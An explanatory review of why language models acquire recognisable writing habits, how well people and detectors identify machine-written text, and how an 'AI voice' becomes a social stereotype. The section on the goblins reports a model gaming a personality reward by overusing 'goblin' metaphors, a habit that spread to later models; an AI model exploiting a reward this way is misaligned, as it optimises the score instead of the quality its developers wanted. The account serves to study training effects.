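Raters who prefer text that sounds normal might also narrow a model's style, even if they don't favor any particular word. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*Verbalized Sampling*, 2025) call this preference typicality bias and connect it to findings in psychology that people like familiar things and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

To test for it, they used a dataset in which people had rated responses for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then measured how probable each response was according to a base model. They modelled the reward as

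r(y) = r_true(y) + α · ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the real usefulness of the response and α is the strength of the bias. With two different base models, they estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, so raters did favour the more typical response when correctness was equal. Equal correctness doesn't guarantee equal quality, however. A typical response may also have been clearer or better organised, and in that case some of the "bias" was good judgement.

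Putting this reward into the optimum gives, for responses of equal usefulness,

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which exaggerates preferences the reference model already had. If γ were 3, a choice the reference model made 60% of the time would rise to 77%. The measured α can't be used directly in this formula because *Verbalized Sampling* estimates it from per-token probabilities, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

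Typicality bias explains narrowing well but explains many tells poorly. It makes common choices more common, but a base model that writes like people should rarely choose "tapestry". A rare word can become frequent only if something favours that word or the kind of prose it belongs to. Juzek and Ward's hypothesis offers such a cause, which is one reason it matters even though their experiment is weak.

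AI judges now supply many of the preferences used in tuning, so their tastes matter too. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small open models through training and had each version judge short stories. They worried about a feedback loop in which training teaches judges to reward predictable prose. But the judges' preference for predictable stories hardly changed when they were asked which of two stories was better. The data rule out a shift of more than about five percentage points, even for the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order of the two stories.

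### Which stage of training narrows a model?

If preference tuning were mainly responsible for the narrowing, a model's answers should stay varied until that tuning begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this on Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, stories and mathematics, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

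The Think version of Olmo 3 reasons at length before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but RL-Zero had only the reinforcement learning. Each change in the table is a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
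| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came before preference training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to its supervised data, about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models. Instruct's supervised data came from more sources, which left more variety for DPO to remove. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the developers built Instruct on top of Think's supervised version, so Instruct's 38% loss is a partial recovery from a 62% loss. Still, the difference between the two models makes it hard to attribute a fixed share of the loss to DPO.

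RL-Zero also doesn't fit a simple reading of the formula, in which a low β always narrows style. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no divergence penalty, which is like setting β to zero, yet RL-Zero kept most of its variety. A low β narrows style only if the reward favors some styles over others, and RL-Zero's reward probably didn't, because it mostly checked things like whether an answer was correct, so many different wordings scored equally well. On creative writing, where the reward gave little guidance, RL-Zero kept about as much variety as the base model. Its writing was also no better, winning only half of its comparisons with the base model, while Think and Instruct won over 97% of theirs.

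Meaning narrowed much more than vocabulary. On creative writing, the average distance in meaning between Think's stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of the variety of its words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so the model was telling similar stories in different words. A model can draw on a wide vocabulary and still use "nuanced" far more often than people do, so this result is compatible with the evidence on tells. But evidence that a model has become less diverse is not automatically evidence that it has developed a recognisable style, or vice versa.

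Other researchers place the loss of variety at different stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured each story's surprisal, or how hard it was to predict, using a base model from an unrelated family. Supervised tuning accounted for almost the whole drop in surprisal, about 9% in one family and 25% in the other, and DPO added nothing to it. But when each family's own fully trained model scored the stories, surprisal fell further after DPO. This would fit the evidence that models share a general manner while each family has its own phrases. Supervised tuning may supply more of the shared manner, and DPO more of the family's phrases. The evidence comes from ten story prompts and models with 7 billion parameters, so it is only suggestive.

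Supervised tuning doesn't have to narrow a model. Skobelev and colleagues tuned four models on people's survey answers and on human solutions to programming problems. Some models started out less varied than the people and others more varied, but with enough data both kinds moved towards the human level. If supervised tuning makes a model match its examples, its style depends on who wrote them. InstructGPT's examples were written by 40 contractors, while Olmo 3's came largely from other chatbots, including GPT-4. Those chatbots had already been through preference tuning, so some of the style that appears during supervised tuning may come from preference tuning in an older model.

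### Was the narrowing already in the base model?

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, August 2026) argues that base models already have strong preferences, which later training reveals and amplifies. Its first evidence is that, for most requests, tuned models' answers had an average similarity above 0.7 immediately after supervised tuning. This evidence is weak on its own, because Schaeffer and colleagues found similarities of about 0.7 even between answers that expressed different ideas.

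Their experiments with metaphors are more convincing. They tuned a base Llama model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 that taught it the form of a metaphor without mentioning any of the five test topics. The tuned model still favoured one image for four of the five. They then added a single metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image for that topic, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. When it compared time to a sandwich, or hope to ice cream, the model did not adopt the comparison and still wrote that time was a river.

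Fortier and colleagues conclude that supervised tuning can amplify convergence, but their results don't quite support their further claim that it can't introduce it. Their model learned a food metaphor about time when they put five to seven copies of it in the training data, which was less than 1% of the examples. A stylistic habit could easily appear more often than that in a real dataset.

They also made base models converge without any tuning. When a prompt only began a metaphor about time, a base Llama model completed it with anything from a rubber band to a worm. When they added "Sure! Happy to help." to the start of the prompt, 87% of the model's metaphors used a river. Base models from two other families chose a thief 85% and 76% of the time. It seems that base models have already learned what a helpful assistant's answer looks like, and that tuning makes them give that kind of answer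 by default.

It is less clear where the base models learned this. One of the three, Qwen3, converged with less prompting than the others, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its original training data may have included more assistant-like text. As more of the internet comes from chatbots, a new base model can learn the patterns of older tuned ones. Fortier and colleagues also studied ideas, whereas Juzek and Ward studied words. The two findings would be connected if a base model also began to write "nuanced" when prompted like an assistant, but neither team tested that.

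### Where do the em dashes come from?

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, traces models' use of the em dash to Markdown, a way of formatting plain text with symbols, such as asterisks for bold type and hyphens for bulleted lists. Much of the well-organised text on the internet uses Markdown, and Freeburg argues that models learn from it to treat dashes as boundaries between units of meaning. When somebody asks for plain prose, a model drops the headings and bullets but can keep the em dash because it is also ordinary punctuation.

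Freeburg had 12 tuned models write essays with and without an instruction to avoid Markdown. The instruction removed nearly all the formatting, but its effect on em dashes varied widely. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 10.6 to 9.1 per 1,000 words, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 9.1 to 0.2. Even when Freeburg banned em dashes, GPT-4.1 used about four per 1,000 words. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 em dashes per 1,000 words, ranging from 0.3 to 17.

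If the Markdown theory is right, base models should already tend to use em dashes. The only base model in the study, a small Llama, produced four in 8,186 words. The tuned version produced none, but the base model's rate was still far below the human average and hardly suggests a habit that tuning could amplify. Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is difficult to test, because amplification could explain a high rate and suppression a low one. Rival theories include the influence of nineteenth-century books and the possibility that raters think em dashes look sophisticated.

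Freeburg adds Markdown to the tuning explanation, proposing that models get the em dash from their training data and that later training sets how often they use it. The evidence for the effect of later training is much stronger. Tuned models range from no em dashes to more than ten per 1,000 words, and the rate in OpenAI's models fell from 10.6 in GPT-4.1 to 1.4 in GPT-5.4. Freeburg also cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said publicly that the company had adjusted the frequency of em dashes in response to users' preferences.

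### The goblins

Researchers have to infer the cause of most tells without access to the model's training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare account of a developer tracing a verbal habit through its own training process. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. Use rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated.

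ChatGPT then offered several personalities, including one called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language but never mentioned goblins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared responses from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to score the responses with those words higher. OpenAI wanted playfulness and hadn't intended to favor goblins, but mentioning them was an easy way to score well.

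The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. A search of the supervised training data for GPT-5.5 then found many more mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool.

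The reward came from a signal that OpenAI had designed for one personality, so the case is better evidence about rewards in general than about the taste of human raters. It does confirm that rewarding a broad quality can produce a very specific verbal habit. It also shows why looking for a single responsible training stage may fail. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a tic, the model produces it more often, and some of those responses become supervised training data. Anyone who examined only GPT-5.5 would have found goblins in its supervised data and could reasonably have blamed supervised tuning, but the habit began with a reward given to an earlier model.

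## Can readers recognise machine-written text, and whom do they wrongly accuse?

Most people do little better than chance at telling machine-written text from human writing. Some people who often use chatbots for writing are very good at it, but the best evidence comes from five readers and from models released in 2024. Even a good reader sometimes wrongly accuses a human author, and where machine-written text is rare, most of that reader's accusations may be wrong.

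Accuracy alone can hide this problem, so it helps to look at two rates. A reader's hit rate is the share of machine-written texts they flag as machine-written. Their false alarm rate is the share of human texts they flag by mistake. A reader who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%, but also a false alarm rate of 100%, so their flags don't help tell machine-written texts from human ones.

### Untrained readers

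In six experiments published in 2023, Jakesch and colleagues asked 4,600 people to judge whether a human or a model had written self-presentations, such as those in online profiles. Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, according to Dibia's *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), when chance would give 50%. They relied on rules that didn't work. For example, they took personal pronouns as a sign of a human author (*LLM or Human?*, 2026), but a model can write "I" and "my" as easily as a person can.

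Later experiments mostly had similar results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that only two of their 24 results on text were clearly above chance. Professional experience often didn't help much. Members of a medical school's admissions committee correctly classified 56% of personal statements, and surgeons correctly classified 54% of research manuscripts.

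That count probably makes readers look worse than they are. Ramos based each margin of error on the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each judged, so a study with fewer than four raters can't come out clearly above chance, even if they make no mistakes. Two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy programme recognised AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet their result isn't one of the two counted as clearly above chance. Most of the studies also reported only a group average, which could hide a few people who are nearly always right.

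Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, found that neither a short lesson nor personal knowledge of the subject made a detectable difference to how well people recognised AI-written replies. They showed 252 people in the UK three replies to health questions, each written by either a medical professional on Reddit or GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Half of the participants first practised on examples, with feedback and notes on typical signs of AI, such as repetition. Half of the participants had the health condition themselves or lived with someone who had it.

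The subject did affect accuracy. Participants were right about an average of 1.42 of the three replies on diabetes and 2.02 of the three on back pain, while guessing would have scored 1.5. Many took emotional warmth as a sign of a human author, and 29 comments mentioned it in GPT-3.5's diabetes replies, compared with one for back pain. (Asked how to make a reply seem more human, one participant suggested "Lose the vagueness, waffle and arse-covering".) But the study used only three questions about each condition, so the difference may have more to do with those particular replies than with the conditions.

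Machine-written fiction seems just as difficult to recognise. Nearly 2,000 people in a Villanova University study could not tell ChatGPT's short stories from human ones, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

### Readers with practice

The clearest exception comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They paid freelancers to read 300 English non-fiction articles, in five rounds of 60. Half came from American newspapers, magazines and a news agency, and the other half were counterparts written by a model, each with the same title and subtitle as the original. The readers labelled every article, rated their confidence and explained their decision, but never learned whether they had been right.

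In the first round, four readers who did not use chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Their average confidence was still 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing tasks, such as editing, flagged 93% of the AI articles and only 3% of the human ones. Russell and colleagues called these five readers experts and gave them four more rounds. The table shows the averages for individual experts, then the errors that remained when the five voted.

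| Source of the AI articles | Average hit rate | Average false alarm rate | Majority vote errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 0 of 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 0 of 60 |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 1 of 60 |
| o1-pro, told to avoid the experts' clues | 74% | 7% | 0 of 60 |

The vote was so much more accurate than the individual experts because they looked for different things and rarely made the same mistake. They mentioned vocabulary, including words such as "testament" and "crucial", in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, and originality in 24%. One expert looked for quotations in which every speaker sounded alike. Another paid attention to names, a useful clue because at least 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude included an Emily or a Sarah. The experts also noticed that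 models tend to write "notes" or "explains" where journalists repeat "says". Some treated dashes as a sign of a human author, although the popular rule treats them as a sign of AI.

Most of the drop in the last two rounds came from one expert, who had taken contractions and slang as signs of human writing. OpenAI's o1-pro used both, and this expert's hit rate fell from 93% in the third round to 17% and then to zero, which shows that a rule that works well on one model can fail completely on another.

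Practice is a plausible explanation for the experts' success. Russell and colleagues found one outstanding reader, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, and all four did well. But people who edit AI text for a living may be unusually careful readers of any text, and comparing five people with four can't separate practice from talent.

### Why the results differ

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, also tested experienced readers. Their 19 participants were researchers and students in language technology, all native speakers of the languages they judged. Across 16 datasets in nine languages, they were right 87.6% of the time on average. Accuracy ranged from 100% on Russian news to 50.1% on Arabic tweets, which are probably too short to contain many clues. Vietnamese Wikipedia was almost as hard, at 50.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that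 models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data contain so much of it.

Most of these tasks were also easier than ordinary reading, because participants saw a human text beside a machine-written one and had to pick the human one. An editor judging a single manuscript has no such comparison. In the standard statistical model of these choices, someone who is right about 88% of pairs would be right about only 80% of single texts.

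Readers may also do better when they know the text might be machine-written. In one small study in Ramos's review, 21 participants chatted with a person or an AI. They were right 85% of the time when the researchers warned them that their partner might be a chatbot, and 52% of the time without a warning. Participants in most detection experiments know what the task is, so the results may overestimate how often people notice AI writing in daily life.

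Editing makes it less clear what counts as machine-written. Model paraphrasing did not fool most of Russell's experts, but they were not tested on articles that a skilled person had revised. Some texts also have no single author to identify. Desai and colleagues had models guess which company's system wrote a text, and also tested whether models can separate the source of a text's ideas from the source of its prose. In one of the datasets they used, the lightest AI edits changed a median of 2% of a text's words. The result counts as AI prose in that test, although few people would call it machine-written.

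None of these experiments used a model from late 2026. The health study appeared in 2026 but used GPT-3.5, and the experts judged text from 2024 models. Readers who rely on well-known tells that the newest models have dropped would probably do worse now, though those who have kept using the newest models might not.

Detection software has kept up with new models, so the newest models' text still differs from human writing in ways that a person might learn to notice. Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly identified who wrote a text 55% of the time, not much better than an untrained person, while Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. On 200 stories written by people or models after the detectors' training ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction.

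### What a flag is worth

Suppose a reader flags 90% of machine-written pages and 5% of human ones, close to the 87% and 6% that Russell's individual experts averaged across all five rounds. The chance that a flagged page is machine-written also depends on how common machine-written pages were to begin with, which statisticians call the prior.

Figures from Pew Research Center can serve as priors. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web and ran them through Open Pangram, an AI-text detector. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. On .edu and .gov sites, which belong mostly to American universities and government bodies, it was about 1% in 2026.

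If p is the prior, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(machine-written, given a flag) = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

The table applies this to 10,000 pages of each kind.

| Kind of page | Prior | Machine-written pages flagged | Human pages flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .edu and .gov sites | 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| All pages | 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
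| Dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | 3,150 | 325 | 91% |

The reader is equally skilled in all three rows. On a university's website, human-written pages are so common that even a 5% error rate produces far more false accusations than correct ones. With the rates from Russell's first round, an untrained reader's flag raises the chance that an ordinary page is machine-written from 10% to only 11%.

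Having several readers vote can greatly reduce false accusations. If five people with the 90% and 5% rates vote, and their errors are independent, a majority wrongly flags only about 0.1% of human pages. A flag on a .edu or .gov page is then right about 90% of the time instead of 15%. Real readers' errors won't be fully independent, because people who have read the same list of tells will tend to suspect the same human-written pages.

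The priors are rough. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center cautions that these are not a random selection. Open Pangram also flagged about 1% of all pages from before ChatGPT existed, and 0.2% to 0.6% of those on .edu and .gov sites, so part of the 1% on .edu and .gov sites is probably error. If the true figure were 0.5%, a single reader's flag would be right only 8% of the time. A teacher or an editor would need a prior for their own students or submissions, which may be very different from these.

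### How much does a single word prove?

Bestvater and colleagues also counted how often familiar signs of AI writing appeared on pages published after ChatGPT's release. The figures are uses per 10,000 words, averaged over the first half of each year.

| Feature | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas (before the last item in a list) | 34.0 | 55.5 |
| 27 "AI words", including "delve" and "testament" | 11.9 | 26.0 |
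| "It's not just X, it's Y" and similar patterns | 0.9 | 2.4 |

These increases are large, but the features are weak evidence about any one page. The 2026 rate for em dashes is about one per 1,000 words, a third of the average in the eight human essays Freeburg examined. The counts also don't show how much of the increase comes from machine-written text and how much from people changing their own writing habits.

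Some words are much better evidence of machine writing than others. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million research articles from the publisher MDPI. The share containing "underscores" rose from 0.8% in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025, while the share containing "crucial" rose from 29.8% to 60.6%. If language models caused the whole increase, they would account for 97% of the 2025 articles with "underscores" but only 51% of those with "crucial". Flagging every article with "crucial" would then be wrong about half the time. Words such as "crucial" and "delve" in human writing also misled Russell's experts, who mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for false alarms.

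The evidence also goes out of date. "Delve" appeared in 4.9% of the articles in 2024 but only 2.1% in 2025, and 30 of the 80 terms became less common that year.

### False accusations by software

The best-known evidence on unfair accusations comes from tests of AI-detection software. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that second-language writers had produced for TOEFL, an English test. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as machine-written, as Schnell (2026) recounts in *Who Wrote This?*. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, so help from AI made the essays look more human to the detectors.

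The likely explanation is that many early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often rely on common words. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) notes that the essays were shorter than the native speakers' samples in the same study, which may also have exaggerated the difference, and that the detectors did comparatively well on other second-language writing.

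Newer detectors make far fewer mistakes overall. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared four detectors and found that Pangram's error rates were close to zero. Only Pangram could detect AI text accurately while keeping false alarms to 0.5% or less. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, found that a newer version of Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one and caught 97% of the entirely machine-written texts.

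An average over English texts can still hide a higher rate of false alarms for one group of writers. Desai and colleagues left out texts in other languages because they suspected machine translation, so people who write in those languages can also take little reassurance from their figure. When false alarms are this rare, even a small increase in their rate can make flags much less reliable. With Carbon's rates, 99% of flags are correct if 1% of texts are machine-written. Carbon also flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram classified as human-written. Some of those articles may have been machine-written, but if all the flags were mistakes, the share of correct flags would fall from 99% to 66%.

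### False accusations by people

Readers may make quite different mistakes from the early detectors. Russell's untrained readers took any "fancy" word as a sign of AI, so they might have been more suspicious of the enriched essays that got past the software. The experts knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do. Human readers might therefore suspect a student less if their English contains mistakes, and more if they carefully correct them. This is a guess, because none of the reader experiments described here compared false alarms for first-language and second-language writers. The human articles that Russell's experts judged came from professional American publications, so the experts' low false alarm rate may not apply to other writers.

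Some people write in one language and use a model to translate their work. Thelwall and Kousha welcome this use because it lowers a long-standing barrier to publishing in English. A reader who recognises the model's style in such an article is right about the prose, but would be wrong to conclude that a machine did the research or came up with the argument. The same applies when somebody has a chatbot polish a draft they wrote in their second language. Counting tells can't distinguish these writers from people who had a chatbot write everything.

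Speakers of varieties such as Kenyan and Nigerian English may also be at risk if they learned a formal style at school, since the untrained readers attributed any neutral tone to AI. But there is little reason to think that ChatGPT writes in these varieties. Smith and colleagues describe a study of its replies to people who wrote in ten kinds of English. The replies dropped 22% of the distinctive features of standard American English but more than 84% of those of Kenyan, Nigerian and six other varieties. If ChatGPT resembles these writers, it is probably in formality and word choice. These studies did not test whether readers accuse these writers more often than other people.

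Polished writers are accused too, although most of the evidence is individual cases. One author faced accusations of AI use in May 2026 over a story that went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for doing so. Desai and colleagues report that the author was later cleared of misconduct. They argue that *Granta* was only a few months too early, since the newest models are now good at recognising AI-written text.

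Other cases remain unresolved. The crime novelist Jerry Falade lost a book deal worth more than $2 million after his agents said they could no longer determine how he had produced the manuscript, according to *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* (Rodriguez Louro, 2026). Falade has said he is innocent, according to a Wall Street Journal report linked in Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026). Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* under similar suspicion. Nobody can count either case as a false accusation without knowing who wrote the book.

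Dibia searched 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers for accusations of AI authorship. Reviewers suspected it in 35% of the reviews of books about generative AI (only 13 of 37), but in no more than 6% for any other category. The books' subject may have prompted the suspicion, but many of them were self-published and some may have been machine-written. Some reviewers gave specific evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others apparently used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing, so an accusation isn't always a literal claim about authorship.

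If readers wrongly flag one group of writers more often than others, an average error rate will make accusations against that group look more reliable than they are. Suppose the reader in the Bayes example wrongly flags 20% of the group's human-written pages instead of 5%. At a prior of 10%, the chance that a flag on that group's work is right falls from 67% to 33%. The reader could not tell this from the text and would probably feel just as sure.

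## How does a set of features come to mean "written by a machine"?

People learn what machine-written prose looks like partly from chatbots and partly from each other. Sociolinguists, who study how language varies between social groups, describe a similar process for regional and class accents. Their work helps explain why readers can agree that an AI voice exists but disagree about what it sounds like, and why a feature may still be read as a sign of AI after models have stopped using it.

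### From unnoticed habit to stereotype

In *On the mechanism of linguistic change*, Labov (1972) sorts features of speech by how aware people are of them. An indicator is more common in one group than another, but nobody notices it. A marker has some social recognition, and people use it more or less depending on how formal the situation is, often without being able to say why. A stereotype is a feature people openly comment on.

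A form of speech is an index when it points to something it occurs with, such as a region or a social class. In *The dialectics of indexical semiosis*, Silverstein argues that an index works only because people share an idea of what it points to, and that this idea grows out of the index's use. Meanings can therefore build up in layers, which Silverstein called orders of indexicality. In */aw/ Goes Dahntahn*, Johnstone (2007) numbers the layers and uses them to trace the history of the Pittsburgh accent, in which "downtown" can sound like "dahntahn".

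First-order indexicality is a correlation that an outsider could observe. In Pittsburgh, the local vowel was most common among working-class men from the area, but nobody in the close-knit immigrant neighbourhoods of the early twentieth century remarked on it. Second-order indexicality begins when people use the correlation. As Pittsburghers began to mix more widely, some avoided the vowel when they wanted to sound educated. At the third order, people name the dialect, list its features and perform it. The name "Pittsburghese" appears to date from 1967, and people have since put the dialect on mugs and T-shirts and in a talking doll.

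Pittsburghers did not all move through these orders together. Esther R., born in 1917, used the local vowel every time and could not hear how it differed from the standard one. Jason E., born in 1987, said he didn't speak Pittsburghese but readily performed it, although he got the vowel wrong the first four times. Dennis C., born in 1951, used the local vowel 62% of the time. When he heard it in a recording, he said it "sounds horrible", pronouncing "sounds" with the same vowel, and guessed that it came from "hillbillies". Readers of machine-written prose probably vary as much. A reader may be able to parody a chatbot but be poor at recognising one, or may complain about em dashes while using many of them.

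### How talk about language creates a register

Agha (2003), in *The social life of cultural value*, uses the term enregisterment for the wider process by which a set of linguistic forms becomes a register that people recognise as distinct from the rest of the language. Agha's example is Received Pronunciation (RP), the prestigious British accent associated with education and class. English had no widely recognised standard pronunciation in the seventeenth century, but by the late nineteenth, many people saw RP as a requirement for the upper ranks of government and the armed forces.

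Agha attributes this spread largely to talk about speech. Someone who read or heard a description of the accent could pass on a version of it to others, who passed it on in turn. Agha calls these linked events a speech chain. The descriptions could be indirect, as when novelists gave their characters accents or the popular press mocked upper-class speakers with spellings such as "kebinet office".

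According to estimates that Agha cites, no more than 3% of Britons fully command Received Pronunciation (RP), but nearly everyone recognises it. In one study in northern England, 29% of people said they used RP pronunciations when they did not. Listeners who rated recordings judged RP speakers to be more intelligent, taller and better looking, although they could not see them. People can therefore come to associate a register with traits that have little to do with what its users are like.

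*Sounds Like a Machine* (Linguist in the Wild, 2026) applies Agha's idea to chatbots. The "not X, but Y" pattern is centuries old, but people who keep finding it in one kind of source start to associate it with that source, then imitate the pattern, mock it or avoid it. The post describes an article by the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro, who wrote the opening paragraph herself to sound like a chatbot, including the sentence "It's an undeniable revolution." Like Jason's Pittsburghese, the imitation works only if the audience already knows the register.

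### The em dash, "delve" and "not X but Y"

Labov's stages and Silverstein's orders correspond roughly, and both can describe machine-written prose.

| Stage | Order | "Dahntahn" | Machine-written prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | First | Neighbours all say it and nobody remarks on it | Models use more nominalizations, but few readers notice |
| Marker | Second | Speakers avoid it when they want to sound educated | Readers sense something odd, or writers rephrase it, without naming a feature |
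| Stereotype | Third | People put it on mugs and perform it | People joke about em dashes, "delve" and "not X but Y" |

Only some features of a variety become stereotypes. Research described on PBS's *From Sea to Shining Sea* found that when people who had left Pittsburgh discussed its dialect, they favoured features that suited their nostalgia or were easy to compare with the speech around them. Ease of comparison may also explain which AI tells became famous. An em dash is visible at a glance, and "delve" was rare enough in ordinary prose to stand out. Participial clauses are much harder to notice, so for most people they remain an indicator. (At least one Wikipedia editor has cited them as a reason for suspicion.)

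"Not X but Y" is a stereotype of machine writing only in its best-known wordings, so a reader looking for "it's not X, it's Y" could easily miss a variant such as "rather than simply".

Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, the guide that WikiProject AI Cleanup maintains, is a very direct example of talk about language. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which editors notice features, name them and add them to the guide, then use its wording to express later suspicions. Of the 797 editors who flagged pages as AI-generated, 66 had also edited the guide. Outside Wikipedia, an add-on for AI agents called Humanizer turns the guide into a numbered list of patterns to remove from text. It had more than 63,400 stars on the software site GitHub by November 2026.

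### Why do two groups give opposite criteria?

Morgenstern and colleagues compared how Wikipedia editors and students explain their suspicions that a text is AI-generated. Editors can put a warning banner on a suspect page and give a reason. The researchers collected all 11,882 of these banners from October 2024 to September 2026, 6,046 of which included a reason. They also used 74 surveys from high school students and undergraduates in Vermont, with 220 relevant written answers. Some students filled in the survey both before and after a workshop, so the 74 surveys may come from as few as 44 people.

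Over 90% of the students thought they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something, but they disagreed about how. Some described AI writing as "flowery" and others as "plain", and some looked for mistakes while others looked for a lack of them. One student said that AI writing had both "extremely formal" grammar and many "errors in grammar". The students agreed much more that em dashes and a neutral, unemotional tone were signs of AI. One wrote that AI text gives "all the 'right' things" without sounding like somebody who cares.

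The Wikipedia editors often complained of the opposite. They flagged text for "promotional tone", for "undue emphasis on significance" and for being "too enthusiastic".

Morgenstern and colleagues attribute the difference to pragmatic infelicity, meaning that a text is well formed but doesn't suit its situation. Friends expect each other to have feelings about a subject, while encyclopedia editors are supposed to keep theirs out of the article. The students' frequent use of "too" and "overly" supports this explanation, because it suggests that they would have accepted a normal amount of the qualities they objected to. The explanation also fits Eckert's (2012) argument that a linguistic feature has only a vague social meaning until it appears as part of a particular style.

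Disagreement of this kind doesn't prevent a register from forming. Agha treats inconsistent judgements of an accent as evidence that different groups within a society hold different ideas about language. *Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives* (Mütt, 2026) found something similar with "slop" and "clanker", insults for AI output and AI systems. Arguing about the words made them recognisable before people had agreed on what they meant or whether "clanker" was a slur.

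However, the two groups may also have been describing different texts. A chatbot can write a gushing article about a town and a carefully balanced reply to a question about friendship, so both sets of complaints could be accurate. Morgenstern and colleagues did not compare the texts or check who had written them. Their category of infelicity is also very broad, and includes Markdown formatting, which is out of place on Wikipedia but also suggests that somebody pasted in a chatbot's answer. Other reasons, such as invented citations and leftover placeholders, are practical evidence and have little to do with a stereotype about style.

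The Wikipedia evidence is also narrower than the number of flags suggests. Three editors placed about 70% of the flags, so the criteria may mostly be theirs.

### From describing a text to citing a page

The reasons that editors gave changed quickly during 2026.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons that cite a feature of the text | about 80% (December 2025) | under 20% (September 2026) |
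| Median number of labels per reason, leaving out bare links | 5 (January) | 2 (August) |
| Reasons that cite the AI noticeboard | under 25% (each month to June) | 53–70% (each month from July) |
| Reasons citing the guide, among those that cite any outside resource | over 94% (to April) | 14–20% (August and September) |

Editors who cited something outside the text at first relied on the guide. From July, most of them linked to the AI noticeboard, where WikiProject AI Cleanup coordinates its work. In 1,475 of its 1,801 uses, the noticeboard link was the only reason given. Morgenstern and colleagues see this as a change from describing AI text to recording what the community has already noticed.

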